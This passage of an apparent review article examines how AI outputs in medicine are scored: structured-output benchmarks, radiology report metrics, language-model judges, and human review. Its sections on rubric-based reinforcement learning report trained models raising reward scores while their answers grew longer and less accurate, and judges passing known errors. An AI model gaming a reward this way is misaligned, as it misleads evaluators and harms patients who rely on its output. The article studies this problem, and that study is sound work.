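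When Ferguson and colleagues switched on the providers' own structured output modes, which use constrained decoding to prevent syntax errors such as misplaced commas, the share of valid outputs fell to 37%. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and all three rejected the schema for résumés, which had worked in 26 of 42 attempts without enforcement. The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on loan agreements, while GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers.

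The scoring method also affects the results in this benchmark. Sports results had the second-lowest score, with 12.5% of fields correct, although 90% of the outputs were valid. The researchers explain that they scored each list as a whole, so a list could fail even when most of its values were correct.

Small models can also read a document correctly but fail to follow the required output structure. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms that a program had filled in with invented names, addresses and amounts. Qwen3-VL 2B got only 34.2% of fields right overall, but 91.5% among outputs that followed the required structure.

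The model often returned the right values wrapped in pieces of the schema. The cause was `$defs`, a feature that lets a schema define a structure, such as an address, once and refer to it elsewhere. When the researchers wrote the definitions out in full instead, accuracy on the affected forms rose from 27.4% to 91.8%. A form check would have caught most of this model's failures.

Large models did very well on the same forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of fields right, and some of its mismatches came from errors in the answer key. But only 82.8% of its forms matched the key completely, because a typical form has 11 fields and all of them must match.

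Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.3% on images of these forms but 55.9% on the documents in the Structured Output Benchmark. A form prints each value next to its label, so the model only has to copy it, and Barzelay and colleagues ignored the order of lists. The tasks in the Structured Output Benchmark require structured answers about tables, papers and old scans, and list order counts toward the score. The model also got zero on the 21% of documents where its output didn't fit the schema. A hospital can't use either score to estimate how well a model will handle its referral letters.

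### GPT-5.6 and web pages

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the newest, but Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.6 in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*. Their data come from users of a company's software for extracting information from web pages, and three of the four researchers work for that company or helped found it.

The researchers had GPT-5-nano fill in the schemas and discarded every output that didn't fit. They then checked 100 of the remaining outputs against the web pages, value by value, and edited 77 of them. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), removed 44 and added 23. Not all of the changed values were false, because the annotators also had to replace paraphrases with the page's own words.

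GPT-5.6's output fitted the schema in all 100 cases and contained almost exactly the right fields, with an F1 of 0.986. Its values scored 0.595. For text, this score measures how closely the wording resembles the corrected answer, so it is not the percentage of values that were correct. It works badly for short strings such as names and prices.

GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, scored 0.640 on the same measure. It had an advantage because the annotators made the corrected answers by editing its drafts, so any wording they left unchanged raised its score. On this evidence, GPT-5.6 has largely solved the problem of form for ordinary web pages. The share of its values that are wrong is unknown, because nobody has checked its outputs against the pages by hand.

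## Do automatic scores for medical reports measure content or resemblance?

Researchers usually test AI systems that write radiology reports by comparing their reports with a radiologist's reports on the same scans. Both are prose, without separate fields to compare, so a program computes a single score for each AI report. The oldest scores mostly measure wording, and in several tests they were higher for a report with a dangerous error than for a harmless rewording. Scores that use a language model to count errors reflect content much better, but they depend on the radiologist's report and the model used.

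### How the main scores work

BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text. BLEU was developed for machine translation and measures precision, the share of the output's words (or runs of up to four words) that also occur in the reference. It also penalises outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE was developed for summaries and emphasises recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. *RadSight* (2026) points out that such scores treat all words equally, so a "no" that reverses a diagnosis counts no more than any other word, and "heart enlargement" gets no credit as a match for "cardiomegaly".

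BERTScore was designed to address the synonym problem. It uses a language model to convert each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report and averages the similarities.

RadGraph F1 compares the findings extracted from two reports. A trained program picks out body parts and observations, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links it to its location. The score is the F1 between the two sets of extracted items.

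GREEN uses a language model to list the findings that match and to count six kinds of error: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and comparisons with earlier scans that are unfounded or missing. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

### A missing "no" and a wrong side

Suppose the reference is the nine words "No pleural effusion. Small nodule in the left lung." One output drops the "no", another changes "left" to "right", and a third keeps the reference's meaning but uses different words.

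| Output | Words | Shared with reference | Precision | Recall (ROUGE-1) | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion. Small nodule in the left lung. | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| No pleural effusion. Small nodule in the right lung. | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No fluid in the pleural space. The left lung has a small nodule. | 13 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are the versions that count single words. The output without "no" is one word shorter than the reference, so BLEU multiplies its precision by e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. The rewording contains "the" twice, but the reference has it only once, so only one counts as a match.

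Recall is the same for all three outputs, and BLEU-1 is lowest for the only correct one. Counting pairs of adjacent words makes the ranking worse. The reference contains all 7 pairs from the output without "no", 6 of the 8 from the output with the wrong side, and 4 of the 12 from the correct rewording. Deleting "no" from a 100-word report would still leave recall at 99%.

If GREEN's model counts the nodule as a match and the invented effusion as a significant error, the output without "no" scores 0.5, while the rewording scores 1.

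Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *RadSEM*, using 599 texts from imaging reports, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. ROUGE-1 was higher for the correct rewrite in 44.7% of cases and BLEU-1 in 56.4%. Ties counted as failures, which probably lowered both percentages. GREEN was higher for the correct rewrite in 98.0% of cases, and the researchers' own score, RadSEM, which never matches two contradictory statements, was higher in 99.7%.

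BERTScore has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. Reversing negations lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same as paraphrasing. Naming the wrong spinal level lowered it by 5.3%, while superficial changes to the structure lowered it by 11.5%. The researchers' categories are a little doubtful, since they treat changing "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion" as a harmless paraphrase and "stenosis" to "narrowing" as an error, but that doesn't affect the result for negations.

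The same study shows that a model can get a high BERTScore even when its reports contain substantive errors. MAIRA-2, a model designed for chest X-rays, began its report on one spine scan by describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. Its average BERTScore was still about 90 out of 100, against 92 for the best model. The two models with the best scores overall, MedGemma-27B and ChatGPT-5.0, were close to chance at identifying diseased discs.

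### Rephrasing, seeded errors and disputed cases

In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight scores in three ways on chest CT reports. In the first test, a language model rephrased AI-written reports without changing their meaning. The text-similarity scores, which include BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the score and the system that had written the report. RadGraph F1 was even less stable, changing by anywhere from −42% to +69%. GREEN and the CT-specific score CRG were the most stable.

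In the second test, the language model put one, two or several errors into correct reports. With several errors, BERTScore fell by about 0.02, RadGraph F1 by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. A single error made little difference to any score, and GREEN fell by only 0.08, which is what its formula gives when 11 findings match and one is wrong (11/12 = 0.92). A long report can therefore score above 0.9 on GREEN even if it puts a tumour on the wrong side.

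The seeded errors were mainly reversed negations and swapped sides, and nobody independently checked that the model had made the edits correctly. If it sometimes failed to insert an error or changed too much, the score drops don't correspond exactly to one, two and several errors. The difference between 0.02 and 0.61 is also partly due to scale, because BERTScore stays within a narrow range even for very different reports, as the spine study shows.

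The third test avoids the problem of scale because it compares only rankings. Experts rated 175 reports on which the eight scores disagreed strongly. GREEN had the highest rank correlation with their ratings (0.70), followed by RadGraph F1 (0.53). The text-similarity scores had correlations of 0.26 to 0.35.

CRG scores had barely changed when reports were rephrased, but they correlated negatively with the experts' judgments. CRG reduces each report to labels for the presence or absence of a fixed set of abnormalities, 18 by default, and compares the labels. Rephrasing leaves the labels unchanged, but so does editing the report to move a nodule from the left lung to the right or double its size. Sharma and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to this reliance on labels.

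That explains a weak correlation better than a negative one. The choice of cases may explain why the correlation was negative. For each of seven report-writing systems, the researchers took the 25 patients with the widest spread of scores. The text-similarity scores mostly agree with one another, so many of these patients probably had a high CRG score and low scores on the others, or the reverse. In such a sample, CRG could correlate negatively with the experts even if it didn't among all patients. The other correlations also apply only to cases where the scores disagreed most.

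### Serious errors and harmless variation

A score that falls after every change would catch all errors but would be useless for comparing reports by different writers. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested both whether scores detect errors and whether they tolerate harmless changes. A language model rewrote parts of chest X-ray reports to make 400 pairs, which clinicians then checked. Half the pairs contain a clinically significant error, such as a 3 cm mass that becomes 8 cm, and the other half contain a harmless change, such as "a 3-cm lesion" for "a 3-cm mass".

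In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs to measure how often each score correctly classified a pair. For each score, they chose the threshold that maximized the lower of its two accuracy rates, one for pairs with a significant error and one for pairs without. They also asked language models whether each pair contained a significant error.

| Score or model | Average score, serious errors | Average score, harmless changes | Serious errors flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
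|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | – | – | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 91.5% | 84.0% |

Li and colleagues found that average BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 scores were higher for serious errors than for harmless changes. The gap was especially wide for negations, where BLEU averaged 83 for serious errors and 25 for harmless rewordings.

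These results exaggerate the problem, though. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with serious errors and often cut it from the harmless pairs, so that a score could not do well just by measuring overall similarity. As a result, the serious errors usually changed a smaller share of the words than the harmless differences did. Random guessing would get 50%, and reversing every one of BLEU's verdicts would get about 81%. BLEU was evidently measuring how much text had changed, and in this test the harmless pairs usually had more changes. It should do better on ordinary reports, where a worse report usually also differs in more words.

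Most of the language models flagged nearly all serious errors but also many harmless changes. The small model Qwen3-8B was an extreme case, flagging 96.5% of serious errors but accepting only 8.0% of harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most balanced, but only with one type of prompt. When Lu and colleagues asked the models first to identify the differences and then to rate the severity of each, the share of harmless changes Claude accepted fell to 51.0%, while GPT-5.1's rose to 69.5%.

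Lu and colleagues also trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 4,000 artificial pairs. Its two results rose from 49.0% to 75.5% and from 9.0% to 80.0%. These gains may be optimistic because the researchers derived the instructions for making the training pairs from the test pairs, although they prohibited copying or paraphrasing the test pairs.

### Weighting errors by consequence

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) scores chest X-ray reports by weighting findings according to their clinical importance, because missing a collapsed lung can be fatal while missing age-related calcium in the aorta rarely matters. GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in the report being scored and in the reference report, and gives each a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or benign. The weight can depend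 on the patient. For example, calcium in the aorta gets 0 at age 75 but may get 0.5 at age 25.

A finding of weight w that appears in both reports earns a credit of

w × w / (w + E)

where E is 0.5 for each significant mistake about its details, such as the wrong side. The score is then

(total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings

A further formula keeps negative scores above −1, and a correct report on a normal scan scores 1.

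Suppose GPT-5.2 gives the nodule and the effusion in the example a weight of 0.5 each. The output without "no" earns 0.5 for the nodule and loses 0.5 for the false effusion, so it scores 0. The output with the wrong side earns 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.5. The reworded output scores 1. A report that called everything normal would also score 0, so inventing the effusion cancels the benefit of finding the nodule.

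Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON with ReXVal, a public dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in reports. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. CRIMSON's τ with the number of significant errors was between 0.61 and 0.71 on four sets of reports, hardly better than GREEN's 0.62 to 0.70. Weighting CRIMSON's own error counts raised their τ from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80, which is better evidence that weighting helps.

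The researchers also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank the reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, BERTScore 6 and BLEU 4. The cases test the principles on which the team built CRIMSON, such as giving no credit for normal findings, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

### Matching finding by finding

If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report, but CRIMSON's score doesn't change if the report omits this normal finding. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) counts such an omission as a critical error.

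Their method uses a language model to split each report into single findings, including normal ones, and rate the significance of each on a four-level scale. The model then matches findings about the same thing across the reports, even if they contradict each other. Fixed rules check whether matched findings agree on whether the finding is normal and which side it is on, while the model grades details such as severity and exact location. The main result is the number of errors above the lowest level of significance. In the example, the missing "no" and the wrong side should each count as one error, and the rewording as none.

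Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch on ReXVal and on a new set of 300 CT reports in which radiologists had marked every error. The table shows the correlation (τ) between each method's scores and the radiologists' total error counts.

| Method | ReXVal (chest X-ray) | New CT set |
|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| One question to the same language model | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 |
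| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Number of words in the report | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Agreement between radiologists | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Word count predicted the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal better than BLEU or BERTScore did. This is likely because reports with more findings offer more opportunities for errors, as *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) suggests. BLEU and BERTScore were almost useless on the CT set, where the three reports on each scan are similar in style and length and differ only in content. This is strong evidence that the two scores measure resemblance.

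Splitting the reports into findings, as RadMatch does, did not improve agreement. When the researchers used a single question to ask the same language model for the number of significant errors, its answer agreed with the radiologists' totals about as well as RadMatch did on ReXVal and better on the CT set. On significant errors alone, the two methods performed about equally on the CT set (0.45 for RadMatch and 0.42 for the single question). RadMatch's advantage is that a radiologist can look up every error it counted.

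Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions for 60 scans. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, though seeing those decisions first may have influenced them. They agreed with RadMatch less often about which errors were significant. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had labelled significant, they kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4.

Counting errors also makes a score harder to inflate. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of each ReXVal report, RadMatch's error count hardly changed, but GREEN rose by 0.08 because repeated findings can count as extra matches. In an earlier project that trained a system to maximise GREEN, reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

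The choice of score can reverse a ranking. One study compared AI systems on a set of chest CT scans with a fixed text describing a normal chest, used for every patient. NV-Reason-CT, the best system, made 1.67 significant errors per report by RadMatch's count, against 2.11 for the fixed text. But the fixed text scored higher on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two reports share in the same order, with 0.45 against 0.25 for NV-Reason-CT.

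### Dependence on the grading model and the reference

RadMatch's error counts depend on the language model it uses. On the same CT reports, it found an average of 2.18 errors per report with Gemma 4 31B and 2.91 with GPT-4.1. The rankings were similar, so either model can show which of two systems is better, but a figure like "2.2 errors per report" means little without the name of the grading model. With MedGemma 1.5 4B, RadMatch found 10.97 errors per report, largely because the model's output often failed RadMatch's form checks and the program then treated findings as unmatched.

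Results can also vary between runs of the same model. Over five runs, CRIMSON's score for a report stayed the same for 62% of the ReXVal reports and 19% of the CT reports, though it was not designed for CT. Over four runs, RadMatch's count stayed the same for 99.5% of the ReXVal reports and 76% of the CT reports.

Part of the disagreement about significance comes from the radiologists themselves. On the CT set, their agreement with one another was τ = 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. A score that weights errors by consequence therefore has to judge which errors are significant, and experts disagree about that.

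None of these scores uses the scan, so a system that reports a nodule the radiologist overlooked gets an extra error. RadMatch also treats any abnormality missing from the reference as absent. In one case, NV-Reason-CT described a tube running from the oesophagus into the stomach, and RadMatch counted this as a significant error because the reference doesn't mention one. The patient had a breathing tube, so a feeding tube would not be surprising, and the radiologist may have left it out.

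Such omissions could change some of the comparisons with the fixed normal text. On one set of abdominal scans, the best system would match that text if just 3% of the system's unsupported claims were not errors. On two other CT sets, the share would have to be 43% and 69%.

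## Do language models used as judges reward form over content?

GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch use a language model to compare an AI's report with a radiologist's. Developers also use language models to grade advice to patients, visit notes and the work of AI agents, often without an expert's version for comparison. On some tasks these judges agree well with clinicians, but they often give an answer with a dangerous error the same score as the same answer without it. When researchers trained medical models to raise these scores, the scores went up while the answers got worse by other measures.

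### What the judge gets to see

In the simplest set-up, the judge is given a question and either scores one answer or picks the better of two. It has only its own knowledge to rely on, so if an answer tells a patient that her potassium is normal, the judge can't check whether it is.

Developers can also give the judge a reference answer or the source record, such as a consultation transcript, for comparison with the answer it is judging.

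Evaluators can also give the judge a written list of criteria, known as a rubric. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI health advice, physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. One criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points, which are negative for undesirable content. An error that no criterion mentions may not lower the score.

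### An experiment from 2024

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge without giving it a source or a reference known to be correct. It compared a chatbot's answers with those of an older model. The researchers then altered all the chatbot's answers in the same way and measured how far the chatbot's score fell.

Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%, although the instructions for both rewrites prohibited changing or removing any facts.

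The comparison is a little unfair, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error only one. Still, a user who acts on the wrong fact is worse off than one who puts up with a rude tone.

### Medical tests with one seeded error

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested how much a judge's performance depends on the information it is given. AI agents looked up patients and ordered tests or drugs in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 copies of correct runs and introduced one error into each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six openly available models judged the originals and the copies.

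The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is about zero for a judge that guesses.

| The judge sees | Errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Errors that change it | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

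No judge could have found the errors in the first column from the answer alone, because the right and wrong runs end in the same words. But the judges did no better when the error had changed the answer, presumably because they had nothing to compare that answer with.

Access to the record made the biggest difference to false alarms, but seeing the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. Some judges also noticed an error and let it pass. Of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, nine included an explanation acknowledging that the reported value contradicted the record.

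Larger judges did better, with the difference rising from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.81 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same errors. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma did worse than the general model of the same size, and it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that every other judge caught.

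Even judges that have the source do poorly at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of visit notes that differed in one fact and gave the judges the transcript of each visit. Eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) at ranking the correct note above one with an added or altered fact, but 0.50–0.63 when the other note was missing a fact.

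Rewording the question or taking votes did not make the judges usable on single notes. It helped to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but even the most sensitive version missed most of the notes with omissions. It flagged 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the correct notes.

### When no criterion mentions the error

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested judges that grade answers against criteria. They took AI answers to HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and leave the rest unchanged. Clinicians who reviewed a sample thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their reviews.

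The most common result was a tie, and the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, the scores were close to chance. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians most clearly considered serious and the criteria were least likely to catch.

The lists of criteria were the main cause. A physician who writes "recommends paracetamol" as a criterion can't anticipate every wrong dose a model might give. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used criteria written with access to the correct facts. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of ties on difficult errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

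They also checked each claim in the tied answers against web searches. This found the inserted error in about 78% of the answers, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the originals. Some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals.

Criteria also tend to reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention the listed items. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects scores for length. On the hard part of HealthBench, the correction deducts about 0.8 points out of 100 for every 100 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. The correction lowers KMed-31B's score from roughly 42 to 25 and raises GPT-5.6-sol's from roughly 39 to 41, reversing their order. But it can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so neither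 ranking is obviously right.

### Formatting, order and wording

Some judges also prefer answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared text in markdown, a simple code for such formatting, with plain prose. Four of five judges chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it in 57% of 30 pairs, too few to tell how large the gap between the judges and the annotators is. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that the measured preference for a bullet point depends on the length of the text that follows it.

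A preference for readable formatting is harmful only when it outweighs differences in content. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found signs of this in criteria-based grading, where graders generally became less accurate at picking a good, concise answer when the worse answer was longer or in markdown.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer et al., 2026) compared six openly available judges with experts at a German hospital. When the judges chose between two discharge summaries, swapping the order changed 17–34% of their verdicts. Their detection rate for errors in letters to cancer patients ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the instructions.

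On summaries of nursing records, every judge agreed closely with the experts about whether a text was comprehensible, well organised and concise (above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement about accuracy was only 0.45–0.68. On summaries of medical reports, however, the judges differed from the experts most about conciseness, an aspect of form.

Giving a judge a reference answer can bias it towards that answer's wording. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that a judge with reference answers relied on shared words more than the experts did, and often missed errors of context. The judge in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) was sometimes too strict, rejecting a correct statement because the source used a different clinical term.

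### Where judges agree with clinicians

Model judges do well on many narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with the physicians' reference standard in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852). In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a judge rated how much speech recognition errors changed the clinical meaning of 50 conversations. It was right in 90% of cases, while two clinicians were right in 94% and 80%.

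*Artificial Authority* describes a judge that graded summaries of patient records on a detailed scale. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks such as data extraction, and 0.64–0.79 for summaries and reports.

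Judges also agree with physicians about whether answers meet HealthBench's criteria. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681). This is compatible with the ties that Farrow and colleagues found, because a judge can correctly decide whether an answer meets each of 11 criteria and still miss a hundredfold overdose that none of them covers.

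### How a score trains a model

The stakes are higher when developers use the scores for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the higher-scoring answers become more likely.

A format reward scores only form. Suppose a model writes four calendar entries in response to a request for a 30-minute meeting. The first two are valid, but one lasts 30 minutes and the other 180. The third has "half an hour" in a number field, and the fourth is missing a bracket. A validator gives both valid entries a 1, even though one has the wrong length, and gives the other two a 0.

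One common method then compares each score with the average of the other three. Both valid entries get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and both malformed ones get 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The training therefore reinforces the three-hour meeting as much as the correct one. Once all four entries are valid, the differences are zero and the format reward provides no further training signal.

A learned reward model is a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers first ask people to choose between pairs of answers. They then train the reward model to give each answer a number r such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

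1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, r serves as the score in reinforcement learning. If people tended to choose longer answers or ones with more lists, r will tend to be higher for such answers, whether or not they are correct.

People seem to prefer formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes on a French website where users compare chatbots, and estimated the advantage associated with formatting at 20.4%, or 11.0% after accounting for length and language. It is unclear from the votes whether users were responding to appearance or to real gains in clarity.

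### Criteria met by worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, rewarding it with points for meeting listed criteria. When GPT-4o mini awarded the points, the model's score kept rising while its score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. On the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned points early in training and 65% later. GPT-4o mini often gave full credit when an answer contained only one of two required elements.

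With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but that judge still used the same criteria. When the panel compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts with the criteria, and the untrained model's on 78.4% without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

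The criteria may explain the decline, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing this balance would prevent the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger decline. Training on medical criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers, fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

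The trained model wrote four times as much as it had before training. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length was not the whole problem, because cutting its answers by 42% did not restore the score.

The researchers traced much of the decline to computing the reward by adding up points. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and it's much easier to write. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

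They then grouped related criteria, awarded points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, and added conditions under which a group would fail. The model trained with this reward scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's score.

A model judge produced both the HealthBench score and the score on the physicians' criteria, so a panel of clinicians might find a larger or smaller decline. Training on criteria isn't always harmful. In a similar experiment with writing tasks, judges that saw no criteria strongly preferred the trained model.

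### Training against a schema validator

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models to write JSON that fits complicated schemas. Part of the reward came from a validator that scored each output by how much of it was correct. They also tested the models on ordinary exam questions, with the answers in JSON.

| Test | 8B model, before | After | 3B model, before | After |
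|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 36.5% | 79.7% | 28.5% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.9% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.6% | 88.0% | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8% | 70.7% | 62.4% | 58.0% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 85.0% | 84.8% | 79.3% | 78.2% |

Validity more than doubled, but five of the eight exam scores fell. An answer has to parse before it can count as correct, so some of the gains on the other three may come from better formatting, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

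The training did improve some values. Some tasks had a field whose description asked for specific text in a specific encoding, and the researchers had put the expected result into the validator. The larger model's success rate on the set containing these tasks rose from 33% to 79%. Training with a validator can teach a model the right value if someone has already put that value into the validator, which isn't possible for a patient whose diagnosis nobody has entered yet.

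The larger model's score on calling software tools also rose from 24% to 70%. It had started close to zero on the tests that required a call in JSON, so much of this gain probably came from calls that had previously failed because of their format. The gain is still useful, since a model can't book a meeting if its requests fail.

### Retrying until the validator accepts

Developers can also use a validator without any training, by having the model retry whenever the validator rejects its output. Suppose that for one referral letter, 60% of a model's outputs are valid and correct, 20% are valid but wrong, and 20% are malformed. Retrying removes the malformed outputs and leaves the other two in the same proportion, so 75% of the final outputs are correct and 25% are valid but wrong.

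With the retries, more attempts end in a correct output, but more also end in a wrong output that looks fine. No visible failures remain to prompt a person to look at the letter.

Retrying can also turn a gap into an error. In the radiology example, the dictation didn't mention lymph nodes, but the template required an entry. A model might correctly leave the field blank at first. If the validator rejects the blank, the model may write "not enlarged" on the next attempt, and the validator will accept it.

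To reduce content errors, a checker has to reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. If a share e of outputs is wrong, the checker's detection rate is d and its false alarm rate is f, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

assuming that each attempt is independent. When d equals f, this is simply e. Ghafouri's judges were in that position when they saw only the answer, so retrying on their advice would leave a 5% error rate at 5% and take more than two attempts per accepted output. One of the best judges with the full record had a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 3%, which would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.8%.

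A model that misreads a chart is likely to misread it again. If it is wrong every time and the judge misses 15% of the errors, a wrong output has a 39% chance of passing within three attempts and an 80% chance within ten. It is therefore safer to limit retries and then give the case to a person, since repeated rejections are a sign that the case is difficult.

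## Do human reviewers notice errors in well-written drafts?

Handing a difficult case to a person helps only if that person notices the error. When researchers deliberately put errors in medical drafts and asked clinicians to review them, detection rates ranged from about 25%, for AI-written replies to patients, to 94%, for one senior radiologist proofreading reports.

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. Many hospitals treat the clinician's signature on each note as the check on its content. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in about 31% of them. In their paper on model judges, Fox and colleagues add that two of the three products had described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who signs such a note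 knows that nobody examined the patient, but has to read closely enough to notice the claim.

### Seeded errors in messages, reports and summaries

Biro and colleagues (2025) put errors into AI-drafted replies to patients and had primary care physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to Fox and colleagues.

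Hospital logs can't show how often reviewers notice errors in well-written drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts an AI wrote for them. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so the figure doesn't show how many drafts a clinician read and rejected.

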